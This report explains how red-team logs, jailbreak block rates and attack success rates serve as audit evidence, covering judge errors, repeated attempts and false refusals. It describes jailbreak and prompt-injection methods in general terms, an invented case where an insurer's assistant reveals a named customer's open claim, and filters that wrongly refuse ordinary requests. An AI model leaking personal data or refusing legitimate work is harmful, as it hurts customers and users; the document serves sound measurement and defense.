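# Red-team logs and jailbreak block rates as evidence in AI compliance and audit

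## What an adversarial log contains and why it is shown to others

An adversarial log is a record of attempts to make an AI system do something its owners want to prevent. Each entry contains the attempt, the system's response, a verdict on whether the attempt succeeded, and the system's configuration at the time. Many entries come from red teaming, which means deliberately attacking one's own system, or a client's, to find out how it fails. Others come from real attacks by people during ordinary use.

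Engineers read these logs to find and fix weaknesses. Executives, regulators, auditors and customers want to know whether the system is under control, so they read the logs too, or more often a percentage computed from them. They seldom have much other evidence. Most public data on the safety of AI models comes from the developers' own testing, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, an article about one attempt to change that.

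### Attacks and the layers in their way

A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The user may put a forbidden request inside a story, disguise its wording, or approach it in small steps over many messages. In a prompt injection, someone else diverts the model from its user's task by hiding instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email. Usage varies, and OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in the security non-profit's list of risks, treats jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection. A count of "prompt injections" under that heading can therefore include users' own jailbreak attempts along with instructions hidden by others.

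A request to a commercial AI system may pass through several safeguards against misuse. Access controls determine who may use the system and for what. A filter, often a separate AI model called a classifier, screens the incoming text. The main model is trained to refuse certain requests. Another filter can screen the answer before the user sees it, and the operator can later search account activity for patterns that no single message reveals. Anthropic says it combines classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring for its Claude Fable 5 model. If a model can also act, by querying a database or running software, limits on its permissions add another layer. Because other safeguards may still prevent harm, a successful jailbreak is not in itself a breach. Business Standard reports that Microsoft advises judging an incident by its consequences and not by the technique alone.

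Safeguards also block some requests from people who mean no harm. These blocks are called false refusals, and developers accept some of them on purpose. Anthropic gave Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers a wider "safety margin" than those of earlier models, which blocks more harmless requests but gives more confidence that dangerous ones will be caught. A log made up only of attacks doesn't record false refusals, so a filter that blocked every message would have a perfect record in it.

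### One entry, field by field

Suppose an insurer runs an assistant that answers customers' questions about their claims, and hires testers to attack it. One entry in the testers' log might look like this.

| Field | Content of the invented entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Learn the home address of another customer |
| Place in campaign | Attempt 14 of 40 |
| Input | Four messages, stored in full, in which the tester poses as a relative of a named policyholder |
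| Response | The assistant declines to give the address, but mentions that the policyholder has an open claim |
| Layer that acted | The model's own refusal; the input and output filters let everything pass |
| Verdict | Blocked |
| Judge | A language model with a written rubric, version 3; no human review |
| Model version | The supplier's exact identifier for the release |
| System prompt | Version 12, stored with the log |
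| Settings | Temperature 0.7; both filters on; read access to the claims database |
| Time | 4 March 2026, 14:06 UTC |
| Severity | Low, on the insurer's own five-step scale |

The goal is the harmful result that the attacker seeks. An attempt is one try at it, and a campaign is a series of attempts in which the attacker learns from each one. The log has to distinguish them, because "forty attempts blocked" and "one goal blocked" can describe the same events. The two usual summary figures can each be calculated over attempts or over goals. The attack success rate is the share that count as successful, and the block rate is the share that the system stopped.

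Whether this attempt counts as blocked depends on the judge, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model. This one was marked as blocked because the tester's stated goal was to get an address, and the insurer's assistant did not give one. But the assistant did tell a stranger that a named person has an open claim. A judge with a rubric about privacy in general would probably have marked the attempt as a partial success.

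The layer field also affects how to interpret the entry, because it shows that neither filter reacted. The attempt can count as a stop when assessing whether the assistant gave up the address, but it should not count as evidence that the output filter works.

The log next records the configuration, including the system prompt, which holds the insurer's standing instructions to the model, and the temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is. Without these fields nobody can repeat the test. Even with them, the outcome may differ. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that an attack success rate applies to one session and may not be reproducible for audit. They suggest repeating the run several times to get a rough estimate.

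Inspect, a free testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), writes a log file that records the model, its settings, the creation time, and the input, output and score of every test item. UK AISI's *Log Files*, the documentation for the format, advises analysts to check the status field first, because a run that crashes also leaves a log. A log that shows no successful attacks may therefore come from a run in which few attacks reached the model. By default, Inspect keeps the raw exchange with the model's supplier only for the first few calls and for errors. For most major suppliers it also keeps an identifier for each request, which an outsider could in principle use to ask the supplier whether the request happened. When a reviewer corrects a score with Inspect's editing function, the file keeps the old score and records the reviewer's name and reason.

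Severity is the least settled field. Anthropic has drafted a scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4. A jailbreak's level depends on the sum of its scores for how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published a framework with four similar scores. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

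Both schemes measure severity against the tools available at the time. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the behaviour would have been serious then. Today every scanner detects it, so the same behaviour rates zero. A severity grade is therefore nearly impossible to interpret without its date and the name of its scale. Neither scheme would apply to the insurer's leak, since both cover only cybersecurity.

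### The mitigation note

Two days later a human reviewer reads the entry, changes the verdict to "partial" and raises the severity to medium. The insurer attaches a mitigation note, which records what it changed after the finding, why, who approved the change and how it tested it. According to the note, no instruction had forbidden the assistant to confirm that someone is a customer, so the insurer added a line to the system prompt and a rule to the output filter. Testers then replayed the original conversation twenty times and tried thirty reworded versions, none of which produced a disclosure. They also sent two hundred ordinary customer questions, and the assistant now wrongly refused four of them. The note's last line says that nobody has tested the fix in other languages.

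Vendors sell software for keeping such notes. RadarFirst's chief executive describes its product as a "shared, defensible account" of the harm, the evidence, the thresholds applied and the response (Help Net Security, *RadarFirst helps teams investigate AI bias, data exposure and unintended actions*, 2026). BotGauge (2026) advertises that its platform turns each failure into a test that runs again on every later release. The insurer would want both the account and the repeated tests. An approved fix can stop working when the supplier updates the model, and only a repeated test would reveal it.

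### Where the records come from

The invented entry came from an adaptive campaign, in which the attacker reads each response and adjusts. Scripted test suites instead run the same fixed set of attacks on every system, so the results can be compared. For example, a jailbreak benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons grades a model's answers with and without attacks and reports the difference as a "Resilience Gap". Logs of live traffic record what users did after release, but no tester has written down the goal of each attack, and nobody knows how many attacks went unnoticed. Mitigation notes and their retests record what the company did about its findings.

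A single percentage in a slide deck may draw on scripted attacks, a week of trial and error, or attempts by people who did not know they were being counted, and the reader cannot tell which from the number alone.

### What each reader wants to learn

Executives mostly have to decide whether to release a system. According to Help Net Security's *LatticeFlow AI offers managed risk assessments for enterprise AI systems* (2026), LatticeFlow AI sells them regular reports that compare risk metrics with set thresholds. The client chooses the systems, the thresholds and how often to test, so a good report means that the system met thresholds the client chose.

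Regulators need to compare companies to judge whether each has met its legal duties and whether the danger reaches the public. Developers have made this difficult because, until recently, they described their safeguards in their own terms, usually in comparison with their previous model, as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave, who leads the testing non-profit FAR.AI, complains that developers listen to people who report jailbreaks but dispute the severity and decide alone when to update a safeguard.

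An auditor treats the log as audit evidence, meaning information that supports a conclusion, and asks whether it is relevant, reliable and sufficient. The company under audit usually wrote the log, so the auditor needs some way to check it, such as rerunning attacks, which requires access to the system. Rules may accept evidence that presumes this access even though outside verifiers do not have it, a mismatch called the audit gap.

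Customers must decide whether to connect the system to their own data and business. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026) reports that many of them cannot tell whether a testing vendor examined the behaviour of a whole system or ran a packaged set of jailbreak prompts. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* is largely meant to help them tell the difference.

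### From traces to findings

A log can have thousands of entries, too many to read one by one, so software condenses them. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe how their company, Dreadnode, does this. An attacking model writes prompts and refines them based on the target's answers, while a judge model scores from 0 to 1 how fully the target complied. From the stored trace, the software then produces a "finding" containing the best prompt, the response, the score, a severity grade, compliance tags and a link to the full conversation.

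A fixed rule sets the severity. A score of at least 0.9 makes a finding critical if the goal was, for example, to extract credentials, and high if it concerned bias. A score of 0.7 makes it one level lower, 0.5 makes it medium and 0.3 makes it low. The tags refer to outside frameworks, including OWASP's list of risks, the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attack techniques and the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards institute. Dheekonda and colleagues call the result "compliance-ready evidence", but the software assigns the tags based on the category of the goal and the type of attack, not the content of the response. A compliance officer can use a tag to file the finding, but not to determine whether the company does what the framework recommends under that heading.

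Totals can also be misread. In a trial on Llama Scout, a model from Meta, Dheekonda and colleagues ran 674 attacks in about three hours and report a success rate of 85 per cent. Their table of outcomes lists 401 jailbreaks (59.5 per cent), 20 cases of partial compliance and 253 refusals. The gap may come from refusals that were counted as successes. The software produced 573 findings, which is 85 per cent of 674. Of these, 421 were rated medium severity or higher, the same number as the jailbreaks and partial compliances combined. The other 152, all rated low, would then be refusals that scored 0.3 or more. This is a reconstruction from the totals, but if it is right, subtracting 85 from 100 to get a block rate will badly understate how often the model refused.

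Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that automated judges misclassify responses and overstate severity. Their platform lets human operators correct a finding's label and then recalculates every total. The results in an executive's summary therefore depend on how many findings a person had checked before it was exported. Some red-teaming tools also belong to companies that develop models themselves. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists Promptfoo as part of OpenAI, garak as NVIDIA's and PyRIT as Microsoft's.

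### Three claims of unequal strength

The vendor Holistic AI promises its customers "Audit-ready security reports" and a "Complete audit trail of simulated attacks". It also offers to replace "We think our guardrails work" with "Documented evidence of guardrail resilience". The claims in these promises need quite different kinds of support.

An audit trail is evidence that testing took place. A genuine log with times, full texts and configurations is nearly enough to show this, whatever the verdicts were.

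Showing that a particular safeguard works requires a test it could fail and a baseline to compare the result with. Anthropic's test of an earlier set of classifiers had such a baseline. Business Standard reports that the attack success rate across 10,000 jailbreak prompts fell from 86 to 4.4 per cent. This is good evidence of how those classifiers handle attacks like the ones tested.

A clean result, in which no attack succeeds, is harder to interpret because a weak test can also produce one. FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models, looking for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as single methods that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports none for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 448 for Grok 4.5. The two weaker models were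 in effect a positive control, because they showed that the test can find universal jailbreaks when they exist. This makes the clean results informative, though they do not rule out a method that works on half the requests in a domain.

An adversarial log cannot show by itself that a system is safe, because safety also covers attacks that nobody has tried and harms that occur without any attacker. FAR.AI published a minimum standard together with its results and stated that meeting it does not make a model secure. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* asks testers to list the threats they left out, because "coverage gaps are findings". The insurer's forty attempts, with the note and the retest, are decent evidence that testers did their work in March and that the company closed one leak. They are not evidence of how the system would handle a customer's repair bill with hidden instructions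 in it, because nobody tried that.

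## How a block rate is computed

Calculating a block rate takes a single division, but someone must first decide what counts as one attack, which safeguards to include, how many tries the attacker gets, and who judges the outcome. Each decision can change the result considerably.

Suppose the insurer from the previous section pays for a larger test of its assistant. The testers choose 100 goals and make 10 attempts at each, so the log has 1,000 attempts. The input filter stops 900 of them. The other 100 reach the model, which refuses 60 and answers 40. The output filter stops 10 of those answers, and the remaining 30 attempts succeed. Those 30 attempts achieve 12 of the 100 goals.

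### Attempts, goals and layers

| What the insurer counts | Calculation | Block rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that the input filter stopped | 900 of 1,000 | 90% |
| Attempts that the model refused, out of those it received | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| Answers that the output filter stopped, out of those it received | 10 of 40 | 25% |
| Attempts that any layer stopped | 970 of 1,000 | 97% |
| Goals on which every attempt failed | 88 of 100 | 88% |
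| Attempts that any layer stopped, after testers add 9,000 easy ones | 9,970 of 10,000 | 99.7% |

The company that sold the input filter could advertise 90 per cent. The insurer's security team would probably report the end-to-end rate of 97 per cent, because it covers every layer. A privacy regulator may care more about the 88 per cent, since a customer's address is exposed whether the attacker gets it on the first try or the tenth.

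The share of attempts that succeed is the product of the pass rates at each layer. The input filter lets through 10 per cent of attempts, the model answers 40 per cent of those, and 75 per cent of the answers pass the output filter, so 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.75, or 3 per cent, of attempts succeed. Multiplying works only because each layer's rate is measured on the attempts that reached that layer. The output filter's 25 per cent block rate is therefore not a sign of a poor filter, since it checked only the 40 attempts out of 1,000 that had already got past two other safeguards.

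The log also can't show how the assistant would perform without its input filter, because the 900 attempts that the filter stopped never reached the model. If the insurer switched the filter off, the end-to-end rate could be anywhere from 7 per cent (if all 900 succeeded) to 97 per cent (if none did).

Some developers publish rates with and without their extra safeguards. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that in a test of Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, an automated attacker succeeded on 7.03 per cent of single prompt-injection attempts against the model alone and on 2.09 per cent with safeguards. The setting can matter more than the safeguards. VentureBeat also reports that the earlier Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment without any safeguards, but that 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded when it operated a graphical interface.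 Each figure applies to the configuration tested, not to Opus 4.6 in general.

Researchers disagree on the unit for calculating an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the rate usually gives the share of goals achieved, although its name suggests a share of attacks. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, define it as a share of attempts. The insurer's log has an attack success rate of 12 per cent by goal and 3 per cent by attempt, and there is published precedent for both calculations.

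The last row of the table shows how the block rate can rise without any improvement in the assistant. The testers add 9,000 crude attempts that any filter would catch, and the rate rises from 97 to 99.7 per cent while the same 30 attacks still succeed. Counting by goal protects against this only if the extra attempts pursue the original 100 goals. If the testers also invent 900 easy goals, the rate by goal rises from 88 to 98.8 per cent. Padding can also be accidental, since automated tools can produce thousands of weak variants by default. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, explains that such attempts add little because attacks that most models resist do not help to distinguish between strong models. A report that gives the counts, here 30 successes on 12 goals, is harder to inflate than one that gives only a percentage.

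### One try or the best of many

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success (p), the chance of at least one success is 9.6 per cent in 10 attempts, 63 per cent in 100 and 98 per cent in 392.

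The number 392 comes from a published comparison by Huang and colleagues, which Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft critiqued. Huang and colleagues proposed attacking a model by varying the settings that control how it chooses its words. On Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported a success rate of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for a well-known rival that adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt. But they measured success differently for the two methods. For their own, they generated 392 answers per goal, 8 under each of 49 settings, had a scoring model choose the most promising one, and counted the goal as achieved if that answer succeeded. For the rival, they generated one answer per goal.

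Huang and colleagues' method may still be better, but we can't conclude that from these two numbers. If 1 per cent of attempts at a goal succeed, at least one of 392 attempts will almost certainly succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the rival method 392 attempts as well, taken from the 500 steps of its optimisation.

A rerun of the experiment generated 49 answers per goal under every setting. The success rate for a single try stayed at about 0.2, except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. Raising the temperature reduced the chance of success on many goals, but on others it raised the chance from practically nothing to slightly more, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries. Two configurations can therefore have the same one-try rate and very different best-of-many rates.

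Chouldechova and colleagues then ran a test without jailbreaks. They took 160 plain requests from a benchmark by Chu and colleagues and sent each one 50 times to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat at a high temperature. At least one answer succeeded for 83 per cent of the requests. Chu and colleagues had reported 88 per cent for the strongest of 17 jailbreak methods on that model, also as the best of about 50 tries, and less than 60 per cent for most of the others. The two results are not strictly comparable because the teams used different judges. Some of the 160 requests were also not really harmful, which makes a high score easier to reach (discussed below). Anyone who reports a best-of-50 rate for a sophisticated attack should first check what 50 plain repetitions achieve. The Llama 2 models are several generations old, so these results show how repeated tries can raise a success rate but are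 not evidence about current systems.

A developer reporting on its own safeguards may be tempted to quote the block rate for a single attempt, because it is higher than the rate for repeated attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives both figures for Claude Opus 5. An attacker succeeds with probability 0.2 per cent on one attempt and 2.0 per cent within 15, so the block rate is 99.8 per cent for one attempt and 98.0 per cent for 15. For its predecessor, Opus 4.8, the success rates are 0.5 and 5.5 per cent. Comparing the one-attempt rate for Opus 4.8 with the 15-attempt rate for Opus 5 would make the newer model look four times worse, although its success rate is lower on both measures.

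Using the formula to convert a per-attempt success rate into a per-goal rate usually gives the wrong answer, because putting the average p into it assumes that every goal is equally vulnerable. In the insurer's log, 3 per cent of attempts succeed, so the formula gives a per-goal rate of 1 − 0.97^10, or 26 per cent, but attackers achieved only 12 per cent of the goals. They achieved those 12 goals two or three times each on average and never achieved the other 88. The formula holds for a single goal with its own p, but using the average p overstates how many goals will eventually be achieved.

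The same thing happens with real data. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 per cent within 10 attempts, and 63 per cent within 100. The formula would have predicted 38 per cent within 10 and 99 per cent within 100. Opus 4.5 is an older model, but the gap at 100 attempts shows how far off the formula can be. The reliable method is to measure the rate at several values of K, or to publish the results for each goal so that readers can calculate it.

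The label "Top-1" is also ambiguous. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some papers use it for the share of goals on which at least one of many attacks succeeded, while others use it for the success rate of the single best attack across all goals. Suppose the insurer's testers had used the same ten attack templates on every goal, and the best template had succeeded on 8 goals. The "Top-1" success rate would be 12 per cent in the first sense and 8 per cent in the second.

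### Errors by the judge

All the figures for the insurer so far assume that the judge was right about every attempt. Let a be the share of attempts that truly succeeded. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attempts that it wrongly marks as successes. The log will then show, on average,

expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

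Anyone who knows the two error rates can solve this for the true rate:

a = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on using an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the judge's error rates from a human-labelled sample.

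Suppose the insurer's judge has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.01. The observed success rate is 3 per cent, so the true rate is (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or about 2.5 per cent. The correction barely changes the total, but the individual verdicts are much less reliable than the total suggests. Of the 1,000 attempts, about 25 were real successes, and the judge caught about 20 of them. The other 10 entries it marked as successes are false alarms, and about 5 real successes are among the 970 attempts logged as blocked. An engineer who works through the 30 marked entries will spend a third of the effort on false alarms and miss those 5 successes.

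This calculation assumes that the judge scored all 1,000 attempts. The insurer's software may instead record filter stops automatically and send the judge only the 90 answers that reached the testers. The judge would then have far fewer chances to raise a false alarm, and the same error rates would imply about 37 real successes, or 3.7 per cent of attempts. The correction can therefore raise or lower the rate depending on which attempts the judge scored, a detail that summary reports can easily omit.

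At low success rates, the corrected rate is also very sensitive to the FPR. If the FPR is 0.02 instead of 0.01, the corrected rate for all 1,000 attempts falls to 1.3 per cent, and at 0.03 it falls to zero. The insurer would have to label many failed attempts by hand to tell these values apart, and the corrected rate needs its own confidence bounds. The formula also requires a judge that does better than chance, with a TPR above its FPR, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. The correction becomes unstable when the two rates are close, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026).

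Automated judges can be much worse than the insurer's. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four of them on the same 596 responses, each of which three people had already labelled. A classifier trained for the task found 97 per cent of the harmful responses, but about one in six of the responses it flagged was not harmful. Three small general-purpose chat models given a short rubric missed between 35 and 94 per cent of the harmful ones. Gao's figures imply that people considered about 45 per cent of the responses harmful, which gives a block rate of about 55 per cent. The classifier would give a block rate of 47 per cent, and the weakest chat model 97 per cent.

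The chat models were also easy to mislead. When Gao put a single sentence of refusal in front of harmful answers, the models stopped flagging between 39 and 88 per cent of those they had correctly flagged before. An assistant that opens with a refusal and then complies could therefore get a good block rate. Gao did not tune the rubric or test the large commercial models that many companies use as judges, and those may well do better. The results are a reason to ask which judge a vendor used and how it performed on human labels, though they do not show that every judge is this bad.

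#### What happens when only the judge changes

Erez and colleagues, researchers at Fujitsu, studied how the choice of judge affects results in garak, NVIDIA's free scanner. They sent up to 100 prompts in each of 25 attack categories to three models: Mistral Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Three runs produced about 23,000 pairs of prompts and responses. They then kept the attacks and responses fixed and replaced garak's built-in judges with a language model, Grok 4.1, using a general rubric. Most of the built-in judges are fixed rules that look for certain words or patterns, such as typical refusal phrases.

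The built-in judges and Grok disagreed on more than 5 per cent of the responses in 22 of the 25 categories. In six categories they disagreed on more than half, with a high of 97 per cent. To assess which was more accurate, Erez and colleagues had a third judge, GPT-5.2, check the responses in those 22 categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. The built-in judges agreed with it 72 per cent of the time and Grok 89 per cent, though the built-in judges did better in four categories. A majority vote among three language models scored 88 per cent, slightly below Grok alone.

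The study's weak point is that its reference, GPT-5.2, is also a language model. One of the researchers labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93 per cent of them. Both accuracy figures could therefore be somewhat wrong, though probably not by enough to explain a gap of 17 points. Erez and colleagues also warn that reported success rates can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction depending on the judge. This is best read as a worst case, because they derive the range from how often Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed, and disagreements in opposite directions would partly cancel out.

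Cost is a weak reason to keep an inaccurate judge. Using Grok as the judge for every category added $5.25 to a scan that cost less than $15. Replacing only the few worst judges raised accuracy from 72 to 82 per cent for 15 cents.

#### False alarms and repeated tries

Judge errors distort a block rate more when the report counts a goal as broken if any one of many attempts succeeds. With an FPR of 1 per cent, a goal has a 9.6 per cent chance of at least one false alarm over ten attempts, even if the assistant blocks them all. The insurer's log shows 12 of 100 goals as broken, but its judge would mark about 10 as broken even if the assistant had blocked every attempt.

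In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in real attacks. They ran five attack methods on four open models, used one automated judge to flag responses that looked harmful, and had people label 6,642 of those responses. One method, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts at each goal and needs only one success. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after they multiplied each method's rate by the share of its flagged responses that people had confirmed as harmful.

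Four other judges did little better than chance on these responses, a finding the paper's title refers to. This result should not be applied to a whole log, because the sample contained only responses that the selecting judge had already marked as harmful. It left out the plain refusals that make up most of a typical test and are presumably easier to classify. For the same reason, the study cannot show how many real successes the selecting judge missed. It is still good reason to distrust a single response marked as harmful among thousands of tries. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several apparent successes for each goal before counting it as broken.

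### Entries that do not belong in the count

Some requests in a test set are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 requests in Chu and colleagues' benchmark, which were supposed to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, they considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly acceptable. Several asked only whether the model could do something, so a reply of "yes" might count as a successful attack. Chu and colleagues had reported attack success rates of over 0.80 in the political category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented them as a failure to enforce the policy.

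In that benchmark, harmless requests made the models look unsafe. But in a block rate, they can make a system look safer, because each refusal counts as a blocked attack. Suppose 20 of the insurer's 100 goals were harmless questions and the assistant refused every attempt at them. Without these goals, attacks succeeded on 12 of 80, and the rate by goal drops from 88 to 85 per cent. The insurer had counted 200 mistaken refusals as successes for its safeguards.

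Technical failures cause a similar problem. If a request times out, the user gets no harmful answer, and simple software may record that as a block. Suppose the supplier's servers were overloaded for part of the insurer's test, and all ten attempts at 30 of the 100 goals timed out. The testers actually tested only 70 goals and got a harmful answer on 12 of them, so the block rate by goal drops from 88 to 83 per cent when the timeouts are excluded. The rate by attempt drops only from 97 to 96 per cent, so the error is easy to overlook in that figure.

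Account suspensions are harder to classify. Schwinn and colleagues left commercial models out of their study partly because sending them harmful material often led to suspensions, which interrupted the runs. The insurer could fairly count a suspension as a safeguard. But if the supplier suspends the testers' account after attempt 400, the other 600 error messages are not evidence that those attacks would have failed from an active account, and a real attacker might continue from a new one. The log should record the suspension once, and the report should leave the untested attempts out of the denominator.

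Faulty responses can lower the block rate as well as raise it. Huang and colleagues removed some answers that their judge had marked as successful attacks although they contained only technical markers. A report should give the number of attempts planned, completed, excluded and judged, with a reason for each exclusion.

### The false-refusal rate

A log of attacks leaves out false refusals, so a report should give the false-refusal rate alongside the block rate. The false-refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that the safeguards stop. In the insurer's earlier retest, they stopped 4 of 200 ordinary questions, or 2 per cent.

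Suppose the insurer makes its input filter stricter. The filter catches 25 of the 30 attacks that used to succeed, and the end-to-end block rate rises from 97 to 99.5 per cent. It also stops 30 of the 200 ordinary questions, so the false-refusal rate rises from 2 to 15 per cent. Someone who saw only the attack log would conclude that the assistant had become safer and would miss the extra refusals. Stanford AIMS Lab argues that a test that rewards refusal in general partly measures something other than resistance to attack.

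Wrongly blocking even 2 per cent of legitimate requests may be a lot, because they usually far outnumber attacks. If the assistant receives 10,000 messages a day and 10 of them are attacks, it will block about 10 attacks and about 200 messages from ordinary customers.

The choice of legitimate requests matters as much as the choice of attacks. Questions about opening hours will rarely trigger a filter, but a customer who asks how fraudsters fake accident claims, because she suspects that one has used her name, is much more likely to trigger it. A useful test includes many such cases, so its false-refusal rate will be higher than the rate in everyday use. The insurer's 200 ordinary questions probably produced a lower false-refusal rate than such a test would have.

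A block rate covers only malicious requests, so it can improve while a model gets worse at handling legitimate ones. In cybersecurity-related tests of its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate requests.

A published figure can look like a false-refusal rate but measure something else. Anthropic states that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 trigger in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. This trigger rate counts justified and mistaken interventions together, and it counts sessions, which may contain many requests. When the safeguards trigger, a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, answers in Fable's place, so the intervention is not a plain refusal. The proportion of legitimate requests affected could be well below 5 per cent, but it cannot be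 calculated from the trigger rate alone.

### When two rates can be compared

Stanford AIMS Lab, following Chouldechova and colleagues, gives two conditions for a valid comparison. Both rates must be based on the same way of counting tries, the same population of goals and the same definition of success. The judge must also have the same true positive rate and false positive rate in both measurements.

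The need for a common population of goals also rules out some comparisons within a single report. An assistant may block 99 per cent of attacks in one risk area and 80 per cent in another. Unless the goals were equally difficult, the gap may only mean that the testers wrote harder requests for the second area. Chouldechova and colleagues consider the comparison sound if the goals in each area reflect what people ask a deployed system, though it then describes behaviour in real use rather than an underlying weakness.

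The same judge can make different errors on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example with two systems on which half of all attacks succeed, and a judge that is right 80 per cent of the time on each. On one system the judge misses more successes and raises fewer false alarms than on the other. Because of this difference alone, the expected measured success rate is 0.46 on the first system and 0.60 on the second.

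Published results contain similar reversals. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an experiment by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a rule-based judge gave a success rate of 24 per cent on Claude Haiku and 40 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64 and 36 per cent respectively. A buyer looking for the safer model would have picked Haiku based on the first judge and Sonnet based on the second.

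Comparing one system before and after a fix requires the same conditions, since a change in its refusal style can alter how often the judge errs. A bad comparison can seldom be repaired afterwards, because the repair requires the result of every attempt, and many logs don't include all of those results. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their paper because the existing records lacked enough detail.

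The test that Schneier on Security quotes uses a sound counting method. Within 15 attempts on the same benchmark, attackers had a 2.0 per cent chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 5 and a 20.0 per cent chance against GPT-5.6 Sol. Judge error could explain even this tenfold gap, because small errors add up over 15 attempts. If both models were truly at 2 per cent, a judge that wrongly counted about 1.3 per cent of Sol's responses as successful attacks, and none of Opus 5's, would produce the gap. Such errors are less likely where the test can verify success mechanically, for example by checking whether the model sent a forbidden email. Anyone relying on the gap needs to know how the test decided that an attack had succeeded, and whether both models had comparable safeguards switched on.

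## What a score on a scripted test suite establishes

Testers choose all the prompts in a scripted suite before testing begins, so no prompt depends on the system's earlier answers. This makes the results better suited to standard statistical methods than those of an adaptive campaign.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven hazards. Disguising the same requests with known jailbreak techniques raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08 to 18.65 per cent. A few hundred prompts are enough for a fair estimate of failures this common.

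Sometimes a system passes every prompt. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 0.00 for Claude Haiku 4.5 in all six harm categories when testers make requests directly, without a jailbreak. How much a zero rules out depends on the number of prompts tested.

### The highest failure rate that fits a clean result

Suppose the insurer buys a suite of 520 prompts that ask for other customers' personal details, and its assistant refuses all of them. Assume for now that the judge made no errors and that the prompts are independent draws from a large pool of similar ones. If the assistant fails on a share p of that pool, its chance of passing n prompts in a row is, as with repeated attempts,

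(1 − p)^n

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this probability to 5 per cent and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

An assistant with a failure rate above 0.57 per cent, or about 1 in 174, would pass all 520 prompts less than 5 per cent of the time. Statisticians call 0.57 per cent the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate. The rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of prompts, gives nearly the same answer.

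The insurer's assistant receives about 10 attacks a day, or 3,650 a year. If they resemble the test prompts, a failure rate at the upper bound of 0.57 per cent would mean about 21 disclosures a year. The true number may be zero, and the clean result is consistent with both.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses this formula to work out which claims a test suite can support. The paper is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a security company's laboratory, and seems to have no published replies yet. Its mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and readers can check most of it with a calculator. Kaur assumes the failure rates rather than measuring them on particular models.

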